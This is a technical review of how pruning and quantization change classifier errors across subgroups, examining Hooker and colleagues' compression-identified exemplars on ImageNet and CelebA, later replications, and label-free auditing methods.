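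With roughly 600 photographs in each group, gaps of this size are well beyond sampling error. For the third row, volunteers saw three labels for each photograph and judged whether all three were close in meaning. If these were the target label and the two populations' modal labels, as in the captions to the paper's sample images, then the modal labels always differed on flagged photographs and always matched on unflagged ones. The volunteers would then have been answering a different question for each group, which may explain some of the gap in that row.

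A wrong target label on a test image can't cause a modal flip, because the networks never train on that label and the score doesn't use it. More likely, an image that confused the original annotator is also hard for the networks to classify. Labeling errors do account for some of the low accuracy on flagged images, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the target label is wrong.

Wrong labels on training images, however, do affect the network. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, gave random new labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They counted how often a network "forgot" each image, meaning that it classified the image correctly at one point in training and wrongly at the next. The images it forgot most were ones with altered labels. This is stronger evidence that unstable predictions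 indicate bad labels than the volunteers' opinions are, because the researchers knew which labels they had altered. However, forgetting during training is not the same measure as a modal flip.

In the 2019 figures, image-quality flaws such as blur, overlaid text or a lack of color were about as common in flagged photographs (11%) as in unflagged ones (13%). An appendix to the revised paper nevertheless lists image corruption among the traits more common in flagged images, which these percentages do not support.

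In tests by Hooker and colleagues, pruning lowered accuracy much more on severely corrupted photographs than on clean ones. On ImageNet photographs with artificial speckling called impulse noise, the unpruned networks scored 42.23% and the 90%-pruned ones 25.29%. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect with quantization. Converting a small network to 8 bits changed its answer on 14 of 10,000 clean handwritten digits, but on 542 when the digits were covered with artificial fog. Networks learn to handle ordinary blemishes because the training data contains them, but it doesn't contain heavy noise or fog. An audit run on clean test photographs could therefore miss disagreements that appear when the model works with a cheap camera or in bad light.

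An auditor can use the human study mainly to predict how inspection time will be spent. At ImageNet's rates, a list of 200 flagged photographs would contain about 40 with wrong or inadequate labels and about 118 with several objects, with some overlap. Changing a label from "desktop computer" to "screen" harms nobody if the photograph shows both. A two-label task about people would have fewer such cases, but it would still include questions with no clear answer, such as whether dark blond hair is blond. The inspectors need a way to record "bad label" and "no right answer", or they will count these images as evidence about a group.

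### How many of the flags are noise?

Converting the weights to float16 should barely change the model's behavior. It halves the storage for each weight but keeps enough precision that average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. Yet it flagged 2,019 images, 200 more than pruning 30% of the weights did.

This is probably because Hooker and colleagues trained each population separately, so the float16 networks also differ from the baseline networks in their random starts. The count of 2,019 therefore includes noise from retraining as well as any effect of the rounding.

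Hu and colleagues measured the effect of rounding alone by converting trained networks to float16 and comparing each with its original. Conversion with TensorFlow Lite, the software that Hooker and colleagues also used, changed the label on 24 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for one network and on 54 for another. Conversion with Apple's CoreML changed 7 labels for each network. A closer comparison to ImageNet is Hu and colleagues' ResNet-50 for wildlife photographs, which was also about 76% accurate. TensorFlow Lite changed its label on 187 of 8,154 images (2.3%), and CoreML changed it on 16 (0.2%).

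The float16 flags are 4.0% of the ImageNet test set, more than any of these. A majority vote should also be steadier than a single network, since small rounding errors in 30 networks will seldom all shift the vote in the same direction. So most of the 2,019 flags probably come from comparing two separately trained populations, and only a minority from rounding. This is an inference from different data and networks, and the conversion software may have contributed more on ImageNet than on wildlife.

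A direct test would be the control described earlier, which compares two populations of uncompressed networks. Hooker and colleagues don't report this comparison. The row for uncompressed networks in their results has no flag count, and the appendix doesn't supply one. The guide to their code, *What do pruned deep neural networks "forget"?* by Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), lists steps for measuring classes, finding flagged images and testing robustness, but none for comparing uncompressed populations with each other.

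If we take the float16 count as a rough background level, 30% pruning added no flags, 50% pruning added fewer than 200, and 90% pruning added about 3,100, or three fifths of its list. This subtraction is crude, because heavily pruned networks may also vary more from one training run to the next. But it suggests that the images flagged by a lightly compressed model are mostly close calls, and that only heavy pruning adds many label changes caused by compression.

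The class-level test is less affected by the same noise because its threshold is based on how much the networks vary. With float16, it found 58 affected classes, close to the number expected by chance. With 50% pruning, the number of affected classes rose to 170, although the number of flagged images hardly changed. Pruning had begun to shift the networks' accuracy on some classes in a consistent direction, which an auditor could not have detected from the number of flagged images.

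The missing control would be easy to run on ImageNet because the authors released their trained ResNet-50 networks for non-commercial research. Anyone could split the 30 unpruned networks into two random groups of 15 and count the images on which the groups' majority labels differ. The pruned comparison would also have to use groups of 15, because the number of chance flips depends on group size.

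## Experiments on CelebA: do flagged images come from the harmed groups?

CelebA has labels for sex and age, which ImageNet lacks, so experiments on it can show whether disagreement can be used to find subgroup harm. In their 2020 experiment, Hooker and colleagues computed both disagreement scores from predictions of hair color alone and used the sex and age labels only afterwards, to check the result. Each population again had 30 networks.

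The "Male" and "Young" labels used for checking record how somebody classified a face by its appearance, not the person's gender identity or verified age, as Park and He (2026) point out in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*. CelebA's documentation gives little detail about who assigned these labels or how they settled doubtful cases. Below, "men", "women", "younger" and "older" refer to these labeled categories.

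### Did pruning harm men or women more?

Hooker and colleagues give error rates by sex for the baseline and 95% pruning, averaged over 10 networks. The last column of the table converts each change in error rate into a number of test photographs, using the group sizes from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023): 180 blond men, 2,480 blond women, 7,535 other men and 9,767 other women.

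| | Baseline | 95% pruned | Relative change | Extra errors per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, men | 2.37% | 2.95% | +24.5% | 44 |
| All errors, women | 7.15% | 8.92% | +24.7% | 217 |
| False positives, men | 0.93% | 1.39% | +49.5% | 35 |
| False positives, women | 4.12% | 4.39% | +6.3% | 26 |
| False negatives, men | 62.65% | 67.92% | +8.4% | 9 |
| False negatives, women | 19.09% | 26.78% | +40.3% | 191 |

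Hooker and colleagues emphasize the false positives, which in relative terms rose about eight times as much for men as for women. But false negatives rose almost five times as much for women as for men, and total errors rose by a quarter for both. An auditor could use this table to argue that pruning hurt men more, hurt women more, or hurt both equally.

One problem is that a relative change depends on the starting point. The baseline networks already missed 62.65% of blond men, so that rate could not have risen by more than 60% even if the pruned networks had missed them all. The rate for blond women could have risen more than fivefold. Counting successes instead of misses makes blond men the group with the larger relative change. The share of blond men whom the networks recognized fell from 37.35% to 32.08%, a relative loss of 14%, while the share of blond women fell from 80.91% to 73.22%,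 a relative loss of 9.5%.

Differences in percentage points avoid this problem, and they give little support to the claim that pruning widened the gap between the sexes. The gap in false negative rates shrank from 43.6 points to 41.1, and the gap in false positive rates from 3.2 to 3.0. By equalized odds, a common fairness standard that compares these two rates across groups, the pruned networks treated men and women slightly more alike than the baseline did, though they made more mistakes about both.

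In absolute numbers, most of the new harm affected blond women. They accounted for 191 of the roughly 261 extra errors an average pruned network made, compared with 9 for blond men.

Hooker and colleagues link pruning's uneven effect to the rarity of blond men in the training data. But the 49.5% increase is in errors on men who are not blond, who make up 41% of the training images. If pruning mainly harmed rare groups, errors on blond men should have had the largest relative increase.

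### The effect of age

The results by age are more consistent. Each cell below gives the baseline rate followed by the rate at 95% pruning.

| | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5.17% → 6.23% | 5.73% → 7.78% |
| False positive rate | 2.59% → 2.67% | 3.18% → 4.32% |
| False negative rate | 21.35% → 28.57% | 24.47% → 33.13% |

Older people had the higher rate on all three measures before pruning, and every gap widened afterward, both in percentage points and in relative terms. The evidence that pruning worsened a disparity is therefore stronger for age than for sex.

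Age also explains much of the result for men. The false positive rate doubled for older men, from 1.12% to 2.25%, but rose only from 0.81% to 0.86% for younger men. These rates imply that older men are about 38% of the men without blond hair and account for over 90% of the increase in men's false positives. Gray hair is a plausible cause. *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024) repeated the task with its own pruned networks and found that the images most sensitive to pruning often showed silver hair or hair hidden by headwear. An auditor who broke the errors down only by sex would see a problem with men but might not consider gray hair as a cause.

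The corresponding figures for women are missing because of a mistake in the paper. The columns for younger women and older women exactly repeat the columns for all younger people and all older people. The repeated figures can't be right, because the error rate for women as a whole, 7.15%, has to fall between the rates for younger and older women, which the columns give as 5.17% and 5.73%.

Subtracting the men's false positives from those of each age group, using the correct columns, gives older women a baseline false positive rate of roughly 7% to 9%, about twice that of younger women and the highest of any group. This estimate is imprecise because the published rates are rounded, but it suggests that the mistake hid one of the most affected groups.

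Hooker and colleagues also don't report how much the subgroup rates varied among the 10 networks. Subgroup results can vary between training runs even when overall accuracy is steady. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020) reports that across ten random starts on tabular data, the standard deviation of a bias score was about ten times that of accuracy. On the blond-hair task, LaBonte and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.9 and 3.4 percentage points in accuracy on blond men, in two sets of three ordinary training runs. Even with the larger figure, the difference between two averages of ten networks would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 5.3-point rise in missed blond men is probably more than training noise. But the rise was measured on 180 photographs, each of which changes the rate by more than half a point, and a different 180 could give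 a different result.

### Comparing modal flips with taxicab distance

Both scores picked out images that the networks often got wrong. The three taxicab columns show accuracy on the 10%, 5% and 1% of images with the greatest taxicab distance (about 2,000, 1,000 and 200 images).

| Compression | Accuracy, all images | Modal flips | Accuracy on flips | Taxicab top 10% | Taxicab top 5% | Taxicab top 1% |
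|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% pruning | 94.75% | 555 | 49.82% | 63.58% | 58.49% | 55.35% |
| 50% pruning | 94.81% | 638 | 50.55% | 63.06% | 58.88% | 54.44% |
| 70% pruning | 94.44% | 990 | 52.61% | 64.08% | 61.36% | 55.29% |
| 90% pruning | 94.07% | 3,229 | 50.41% | 62.35% | 56.60% | 50.10% |
| 95% pruning | 93.39% | 5,057 | 45.57% | 60.53% | 51.99% | 43.43% |
| 99% pruning | 90.98% | 8,754 | 39.84% | 49.93% | 39.75% | 29.21% |
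| 8-bit weights | 94.65% | 404 | 48.90% | 61.69% | 54.89% | 45.65% |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 94.65% | 414 | 48.13% | 61.68% | 54.41% | 45.15% |

At 90% pruning, accuracy on the modal flips is lower than on taxicab's top 10% or top 5%, and about the same as on its top 1%. But there are 3,229 flips and only about 200 images in the top 1%, and a taxicab list gets harder as it gets shorter because only the images with the largest distances remain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal sizes make the two scores hard to compare.

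At 70% pruning, the two lists are nearly the same size, with 990 modal flips and 998 images in taxicab's top 5%. Accuracy is 52.61% on the flips and 61.36% on the taxicab list, so an average network makes about 469 errors on the first and 386 on the second. At 30% and 50% pruning, the flips are even harder than taxicab's much shorter top 1%. So for light compression, the simpler score, modal flips, gives the list with more errors.

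A longer taxicab list includes more of the errors. At 90% pruning, the top tenth of the photographs contains about 750 of the roughly 1,180 errors that an average pruned network makes on the whole test set, so inspecting that tenth would find nearly two thirds of them.

### Problems with the published figures

The table almost certainly reports the accuracy of the compressed networks. The accuracy it lists for all images changes with the level of compression and matches the compressed networks' accuracy at each level, whereas the uncompressed networks' accuracy would stay the same. In their text, Hooker and colleagues give 49.82% and 55.35% as the accuracy of the *uncompressed* networks on images flagged at 90% pruning, but the table has both numbers in the row for 30% pruning.

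The 2021 revision of the earlier paper by Hooker and colleagues repeats most of these figures in an appendix and again attributes them to uncompressed networks. It also gives the same accuracy for unflagged images as for all images. That can't be correct either, because leaving out the 555 images flagged at 30% pruning, half of which the networks get wrong, would raise accuracy from about 94.8% to 96.0%.

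A more serious problem is that the number of modal flips at high sparsity is inconsistent with the accuracy figures. The test set has 19,962 images, so networks with 94.07% accuracy make about 1,180 errors each. But 3,229 flips at 50.41% accuracy would mean about 1,600 errors on the flagged images alone.

At 95% and 99% pruning, the reported numbers of modal flips are higher than the networks' total errors allow, regardless of the accuracy on flagged images. With two labels, a modal flip means that one population's modal label is wrong, so at least 15 of its 30 networks misclassify that image. The 5,057 flips at 95% pruning would need at least 75,855 errors, but the 60 networks together make only about 71,100 on the entire test set. At 99% pruning, the flips would need about 131,000 errors, and the networks make about 86,000.

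The 2021 revision describes the flips at 90% pruning as 16.17% of the CelebA test set, which matches 3,229 out of about 20,000, so counting over a larger collection of images does not explain the mismatch. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong. The counts up to 70% pruning and for quantization pass both tests, so the comparison at 70% is still valid, but the larger counts are poor evidence of how much of a dataset heavy pruning would flag.

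### Why low accuracy on modal flips is partly built in

Hooker and colleagues present the low accuracy on flagged images as evidence that the scores find challenging examples. For modal flips, most of this result follows from the definition, as it did on ImageNet, because the two majorities disagree and can't both be right. With only two labels, exactly one majority is right on every flipped image.

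The two majorities' accuracies on the flipped images therefore always add up to 100%. Suppose 600 images flip, and pruning corrects 290 and makes the other 310 wrong. The baseline majority is right on 310 of the 600, or 51.7%, and the pruned majority on 290, or 48.3%. Both figures are near 50% whenever pruning barely changes overall accuracy, because corrections and new errors then nearly cancel out. The published figures average individual networks instead of taking a majority, but from 30% to 70% pruning they still fall between 49.82% and 52.61%.

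Two populations of *uncompressed* networks would also score about 50% on the images where their majorities differ, because neither has an advantage. So, as on ImageNet, low accuracy on the flips can't show that pruning caused them.

The same reasoning applies to a second finding. Hooker and colleagues report that accuracy is lower on modal flips than on the whole test set, by 45.86% for the baseline and 52.51% for the networks pruned to 99%, and conclude that compressed models are far more sensitive to these images. But majority accuracy can change only on the flips, because the majority label stays the same on every other image. If pruning makes the majority label wrong on 30 of 1,000 images and corrects it on 20 others, majority accuracy falls by one point overall, but from 60% to 40% on the 50 flips. Measuring accuracy only on the flips therefore magnifies any loss, even one spread evenly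 among groups.

Taxicab distance has a weaker version of this built-in effect. With 30 networks in each population, a distance of 20 means that ten more networks are wrong in one population than in the other, so the average accuracy of the two populations on that image can be at most 83%. This cap falls as the distance grows, reaching 50% when the populations vote unanimously for opposite labels.

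Accuracy well below 50% is more informative. At 99% pruning, the pruned networks are right only 29.21% of the time on taxicab's top 1%. If votes had moved towards the right label as often as away from it, accuracy would have been close to 50%. Most of the large movements were towards the wrong label, so the top 1% contains images that heavy pruning damaged.

### Are rare attributes over-represented among flagged images?

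To show whether flagged images come from harmed groups, Hooker and colleagues rely on one plot of CelebA's attributes. None of the accuracy figures above measure this. The plot compares each attribute's share of the training images with its relative representation among images with a high taxicab distance. They report that attributes with a small share of the training data are over-represented among the flagged images.

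The caption's threshold of "80%" is ambiguous. No networks had 80% sparsity, so the threshold is probably the 80th percentile of taxicab distance. In that case the plot describes a fifth of the images, about 4,000 photographs, and the caption doesn't give the level of pruning. Comparing flagged images with the training data is a smaller concern, because *ExMap* (2024) shows that the four groups defined by sex and blond hair occur in almost the same proportions in the training and test data.

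Relative representation can also rise higher for rare attributes. If every flagged image has an attribute found in 80% of all images, that attribute is over-represented by a factor of only 1.25, the most it can reach, while an attribute found in 1% can reach a factor of 100. The highest values in a plot of these factors will therefore tend to be for rare attributes, so an auditor would need to know whether rare attributes were over-represented on average or only varied more.

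An attribute can also be rare without marking a harmed group. Hats, for example, are uncommon and hide hair, which makes photographs difficult to classify for reasons unrelated to sex or age. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) notes that not every Compression Identified Exemplar represents a problem. The plot also shows each attribute separately, so it has no data point for blond men, who have by far the worst false negative rate.

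An auditor would learn more from two other numbers. Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the harmed group, and recall is the share of the harmed group that appears on the list. Hooker and colleagues report neither. Both follow from the degree of over-representation:

precision = over-representation × the group's share of all images

recall = over-representation × the list's share of all images

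Blond men are 0.9% of the test images. Suppose they were twice as common on a list containing a fifth of the test set. Precision would be 1.8% and recall 40%. The list would contain about 72 blond men among 4,000 photographs, so an inspector would look through about 55 photographs to find each one. The plot could correctly show that blond men were clearly over-represented even though the list was nearly useless for discovering this group by eye.

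An auditor with target labels could instead list the baseline's mistakes, without using the variants or any attribute labels. An average baseline network makes about 1,059 errors on the test set, and about 113 of them are blond men it has missed, so the list would have a precision of 11% and a recall of 63% for blond men. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) made a similar list of the training images that a deliberately limited network misclassified. That list had a precision of 9.4% and a recall of 94.7% for blond men. About three quarters of its images showed blond women, whom that network also missed often.

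LaBonte and colleagues measured how many blond men a disagreement list contains, though they used variants of a single network instead of pruned populations. Blond men were 1% of the images they searched. They made up 13% of the list when the variant was the same network with some units in its last layer randomly switched off, but only 2% when it was a copy saved earlier in training. They made up 25% of a list of the network's most confident mistakes, which requires target labels. The lists could differ in length, because the researchers chose the best size for each method from 20, 100 and 500 images. Even so, the gap between 13% and 2% means that success with one kind of variant is weak evidence about another, and pruned networks would need their own measurement.

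LaBonte and colleagues also prove that, under simplified conditions, disagreement is greater for people who don't fit the usual pattern. For example, a network might score a photograph by adding two clues, how the hair looks and the person's sex, each multiplied by a weight. In similar photographs of a blond woman and a blond man, the hair counts 3 towards "blond", but sex counts 2 towards "blond" for the woman and 2 against it for the man. If a variant shifts 0.1 of weight from sex to hair, the woman's score changes by only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, because the two adjustments partly cancel. The man's score changes by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the weight shifted the other way, both scores would change by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the man's score changes more whichever network relies more on sex.

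The proof assumes that both networks have learned the same clues and differ only in how they weight them, that the two weights add up to the same total in each network, and that every target label is correct. Networks trained separately and then pruned may not meet these conditions.

The argument applies to women without blond hair as well as to blond men. Such a woman's hair counts against "blond" and her sex counts towards it, so the two clues conflict. The test set contains 54 of these women for every blond man, so their photographs could fill most of the list even if disagreement worked exactly as the theorem describes.

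## Replication with better pruning, and uncertainty from a single model

The main re-examination of the CelebA result is Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh's *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023). They pruned ResNet-18 to between 80% and 99.5% sparsity and found little added bias until they had removed more than 90–95% of the weights. They also questioned whether an auditor needs variants, because the images whose predicted label changed after pruning were mostly ones on which an unpruned network was already uncertain.

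### A different pruning recipe

Hooker and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer, while Iofinova and colleagues ranked all the network's weights together and removed the smallest. Suppose one layer has 1,000 large weights and another has 99,000 mostly small ones. Pruning each layer to 90% sparsity leaves the first layer with only 100 weights, while pruning the network as a whole to 90% can leave all 1,000.

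They also trained for longer. Most of their networks learned all 40 CelebA attributes at once, in 100 passes through the training data. They began pruning after the tenth pass and increased the sparsity every ten passes. The last 20 passes let the network recover at its final sparsity. They repeated each experiment from five random starts.

With this recipe, average accuracy over the 40 attributes rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.5% at 98% sparsity, and was still 91.1% at 99.5%. Iofinova and colleagues credit both the pruning method and the longer training, but they changed the two together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Pruning across the whole network isn't always better. On a question-answering model, Boggust and colleagues found that it badly damaged the answers, while a layer-specific method matched the original model. Much of the damage came from removing weights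 in the few small layers that keep the network's internal signals on a stable scale.

### Bias amplification

Iofinova and colleagues did not compare error rates by sex and age, as the 2020 study did. Their main measure was bias amplification, which is the extent to which a model exaggerates an association between a target label and a group. Let A be the true target label, Ã the model's prediction, and g the group that has the label more often in the training data. If N counts test examples, then:

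bias amplification = N(Ã = 1, group g) / N(Ã = 1) − N(A = 1, group g) / N(A = 1)

The first fraction is the group's share of the people the model gives the label to, and the second is its share of the people who actually have it. Suppose 100 people in the test photographs are blond and 90 of them are women. If the model labels 100 people blond and 95 of them are women, its bias amplification for women is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

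The measure can be averaged over many attributes, and it isn't directly affected by a general reluctance to predict rare labels. But it doesn't measure error. If the same model labels only 60 people blond and 54 of them are women, its bias amplification is zero, even though it has missed at least 40 blond people.

Women are 93.2% of the blond people in the CelebA test set. The error rates published by Hooker and colleagues imply that women were about 94.6% of the people their unpruned networks labeled blond, a bias amplification of 1.4 points. At 95% sparsity the share was 93.3%, so the bias amplification had almost vanished. Yet the pruned networks missed more blond men and more blond women than the unpruned networks did. The measure improved because the pruned networks labeled fewer women blond and wrongly labeled about 35 more men blond, which offset the blond men they missed. So one study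 can report more errors and the other no added bias without contradicting each other.

### How bias changed with sparsity

These are the averages for networks trained on all 40 attributes. Bias amplification is in percentage points, and a prediction counts as uncertain if the network's score for the label is between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Sparsity | Accuracy | Bias amplification by sex | Bias amplification by age | Uncertain predictions |
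|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 1.7 | 0.6 | 13.9% |
| 80% | 90.8% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 17.2% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 2.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 2.4 | 0.9 | 20.7% |
| 98% | 91.5% | 2.9 | 0.8 | 23.7% |
| 99% | 91.5% | 3.4 | 1.0 | 25.6% |
| 99.5% | 91.1% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 27.6% |

By sex, pruning added 0.4 points at 90% sparsity, 0.7 at 95% and 2.3 at 99.5%. The 0.7-point increase is 40% of the starting value, so whether it is "little" is a matter of judgment. Accuracy can't serve as a warning sign, because the table shows that it rose while bias amplification doubled.

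Most of the increase came from vague attributes. For "oval face", bias amplification by sex rose from 4.2 points to 17.0 at 99.5% sparsity, and for "big nose" from 3.3 to 12.1. For blond hair, it was 2.4 points both without pruning and at 90% sparsity, and 3.6 at 99.5%. People can disagree about whether a face is oval, so a network with little capacity may rely on whatever else predicts the label, including the person's sex.

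Bias amplification can also be negative, so positive and negative values partly cancel in the averages. For "wearing necklace", the value by age fell from −2.2 to −34.4 points. Without that attribute, the average by age would have reached 2.5 points at 99.5% sparsity instead of 1.5. The necklace result is partly an artifact, since the standard CelebA images cut people off at the neck. When Iofinova and colleagues repeated the experiment with uncropped photographs, the values for the sparsest networks were between −6 and −3 points, compared with between −34 and −21 before.

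They link the rise at high sparsity to a loss of distinct features. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so at 99.5% sparsity fewer than 60,000 remain to recognize 40 attributes. The predictions also became more dependent on one another, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. On average, the other 39 predictions explained 31% of the variation in a given prediction before pruning and 36% at 99.5% sparsity.

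Part of the added bias came from the cutoff that turns a score into a label. As sparsity rose, the rate at which the networks assigned the rarer label fell from 90% of its true frequency to 81%. Iofinova and colleagues reset the cutoff for each attribute so that the label appeared at the right rate in a validation set. This adjustment used no information about sex or age, yet it nearly eliminated the bias effects at sparsities up to 90%.

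### Training on one attribute or on forty

Hooker and colleagues trained their networks to predict only blond hair. Iofinova and colleagues also trained single-attribute networks, for seven labels including blond hair, but got a different pattern. Sparsity had very little effect on bias amplification by sex, which was already high before pruning. An unpruned network had a bias amplification of about 15 points for "oval face" when trained on that label alone, and 4 points when trained on all 40 labels. For "big nose", the figures were 11 and 3. An unpruned single-attribute network was roughly as biased as a 40-attribute network at 99.5% sparsity.

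Learning many attributes may force a network to develop richer features, so that it relies less on a person's sex, and extreme pruning may remove this advantage. Adding one more attribute isn't enough. Networks trained on pairs such as "big nose" and "male" amplified bias about as much as networks trained on a single attribute.

They also added a false clue to the training data of single-attribute networks. In one version, they converted 95% of the photographs with the target label to grayscale, but only 5% of the others. Bias amplification with respect to the clue was substantial in every network, pruned or not, and rose only slightly with sparsity.

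The single-attribute result suggests that an auditor may learn very little from disagreement between a network and its pruned variants if the network is strongly biased from the start and pruning leaves that bias unchanged.

### What is due to compression, and what to the recipe

The recipe caused the loss of accuracy at 90% sparsity in the 2020 experiment, since another recipe avoided it. The recipe also determined how biased a network was before pruning and whether pruning increased that bias. The increase in bias above 95% sparsity is better evidence that compression has an effect, because it recurred when Iofinova and colleagues pruned networks that were already trained and when they used ResNet-50 or the smaller MobileNet. But it appeared only in networks that learned many attributes together.

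Results on a wildlife dataset with 182 species more directly support the idea that pruning harms rare cases most. Iofinova and colleagues used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms, and weighted every species equally. The score was 50.1% both without pruning and at 90% sparsity, then fell to 48.2% at 95% and 43.7% at 98%. On photographs from familiar cameras, scores fell most for species with 6 to 50 test images and barely changed for those with more than 50. On a second animal dataset, they found no significant increase in bias amplification.

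Pruning across the whole network does not by itself keep errors even between groups. When Boggust and colleagues pruned this way on the blond-hair task, errors at 99% sparsity rose by 145.5% for men and 64.9% for women. They had one network at each sparsity, so they couldn't measure variation between training runs. These increases are also relative. If their unpruned network had the error rates that Hooker and colleagues measured, the increases would be about 3.4 percentage points for men and 4.6 for women, so the larger increase would be for women.

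The newer evidence is just as dependent on the method. In speech recognition, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed whole layers from the part of a model that processes sound, then retrained the connection to its language model. They measured the word error rate, roughly the number of transcription mistakes per 100 words spoken:

| Layers removed | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
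|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.9 |

Removing two layers improved average performance but made errors more common for Black speakers, which an audit of averages would miss. With eight layers removed, the racial gap in points had nearly doubled, but the ratio of the two groups' error rates had hardly changed because both rates had roughly doubled. The gap between men and women grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points, while the gap between age groups narrowed. In a second collection of recordings, the gaps between accents did not clearly widen.

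Kolluri and colleagues trained each model from a single random start, so their significance test for the 0.9-point rise among Black speakers accounts for the choice of recordings but not for variation between training runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six speech models that differed only in their random starts. For Black speakers, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error calculated from a single run. Compression had a significant effect on disparities in only two of seven comparisons, and the two effects went in opposite directions. If training runs varied that much for Kolluri and colleagues, the 0.9-point rise could not be distinguished from that variation, though the 11-point growth in the gap at eight layers probably could.

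What a method removes also matters. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) kept all of an image model's weights but discarded half the patches it divides each picture into. Averaged over eight datasets, five standard ways of choosing the patches changed accuracy on the worst-served group by about 7% or less in relative terms, while a method that kept the patches most similar to a text description lowered it by 36.7%. For language models, *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) describes an earlier study in which group disparities rose slightly at high sparsity with both layer-by-layer and whole-network pruning.

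### Can one model's uncertainty replace the comparison?

Iofinova and colleagues also computed modal flips, using five unpruned and five pruned networks at each sparsity. Uncertain predictions were far more common among the flagged images than in the whole test set, and in several of their setups most flagged images had uncertain predictions. They point out that finding flips requires training many networks and that the resulting list applies to only one sparsity. An unpruned network's uncertainty scores are available before pruning. If the images with the most uncertain predictions are the same ones that flip, an auditor could skip training the variants.

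Some of this overlap comes from using small populations. When each network has a 70% chance of choosing a given label, two identically trained populations of five have opposite majorities about 27% of the time, compared with 1.3% for populations of 30. Populations of five will therefore flag many images with close votes by chance, and a single network is likely to be uncertain about those same images. Larger populations might produce a list that overlaps less with the uncertain images.

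Counting votes was originally a way to avoid relying on badly calibrated scores, but the 0.1–0.9 band depends on calibration. The unpruned 40-attribute networks were overconfident, with an average calibration error of 5.4 points, compared with 1.3 at 99.5% sparsity. The increase in uncertain predictions may therefore partly reflect better calibration rather than greater difficulty. An auditor can avoid this problem by ranking images by how close their scores are to 0.5, because rescaling a network's confidence by a single factor doesn't change the ranking. Pruning also doesn't always make models less decisive. The language models in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) chose "unknown" less often as sparsity rose.

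### The override test

To test whether uncertainty can be used to find the predictions that matter for bias, Iofinova and colleagues ranked the test images by the unpruned network's uncertainty about each attribute and replaced the pruned network's labels for the most uncertain images with the correct ones. Correcting 5% of the examples lowered the mean bias amplification of the 99.5%-sparse model by 23%, and correcting 10% lowered it by 35%. If those percentages apply to the average by sex, that average would fall from 4.0 points to 3.1 and 2.6, respectively, still above the unpruned network's 1.7.

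Correcting a random 5% of labels would lower bias amplification by only about 5%, so choosing which predictions to fix by their uncertainty works much better than choosing at random. Substituting the unpruned network's labels, which needs no human work, also helped at 99% and 99.5% sparsity but helped less for denser networks, where pruning had added little bias.

The test measured only how much a known bias fell, though. Iofinova and colleagues changed labels only for attributes on which the unpruned network already showed positive bias amplification, and calculating bias amplification requires labels for sex, age or another protected attribute. They didn't check whether someone looking through the uncertain images would notice a harmed group. They also didn't correct an equal number of images chosen by disagreement, so we can't tell from the 23% whether uncertainty or disagreement is the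 better way to select images.

### Confident mistakes

An auditor who inspects only uncertain predictions will miss a model's confident errors, which can be common in harmed groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers abstain when their confidence was low. On the CelebA hair-color task, average accuracy rose as the classifier abstained more often, but accuracy on the worst-served group fell. Within that group, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

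They explain this with a signed margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. If a group's margins are spread symmetrically around a negative average, most of its predictions are wrong, and large negative margins are more common than large positive ones. Discarding the least confident predictions then leaves a higher proportion of mistakes. Jones and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the shape of the distribution, accuracy that starts below 50% always falls as the least confident predictions are discarded. Accuracy on blond men starts below 50%, since the unpruned networks in the 2020 study recognized only 37% of them.

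Comparing variants can catch some of these mistakes. Suppose one network gives a blond man a score of 0.03 for "blond" and a pruned network gives him 0.80. The first score suggests an easy case, but the disagreement shows that the answer depends on which network the developer used. A population of networks can split evenly even when every network in it is confident.

This advantage may be small in practice, because confident predictions were a minority of the flagged images in several of Iofinova and colleagues' tests, and neither method can detect a mistake that every network makes confidently. Variants that take little compute to produce may not help much either. Jones and colleagues got similar results when they estimated confidence by randomly switching off parts of the same network and observing how its predictions changed.

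### Other selectors that need no attribute labels

Variance of gradients uses snapshots of one network saved during training. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, calculate how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for a label in each snapshot, measure how much that effect varies across snapshots, and average the variation over all pixels. They then compare each image with others in its class. Three snapshots from late in training were enough for a stable ranking. With snapshots from the start of training, the network made fewer errors on high-variation images, the opposite of the late-training result. The method also works with the network's predicted label in place of the target label. They propose it for audits without attribute labels, but tested it on CIFAR and ImageNet, which have no protected groups to find.

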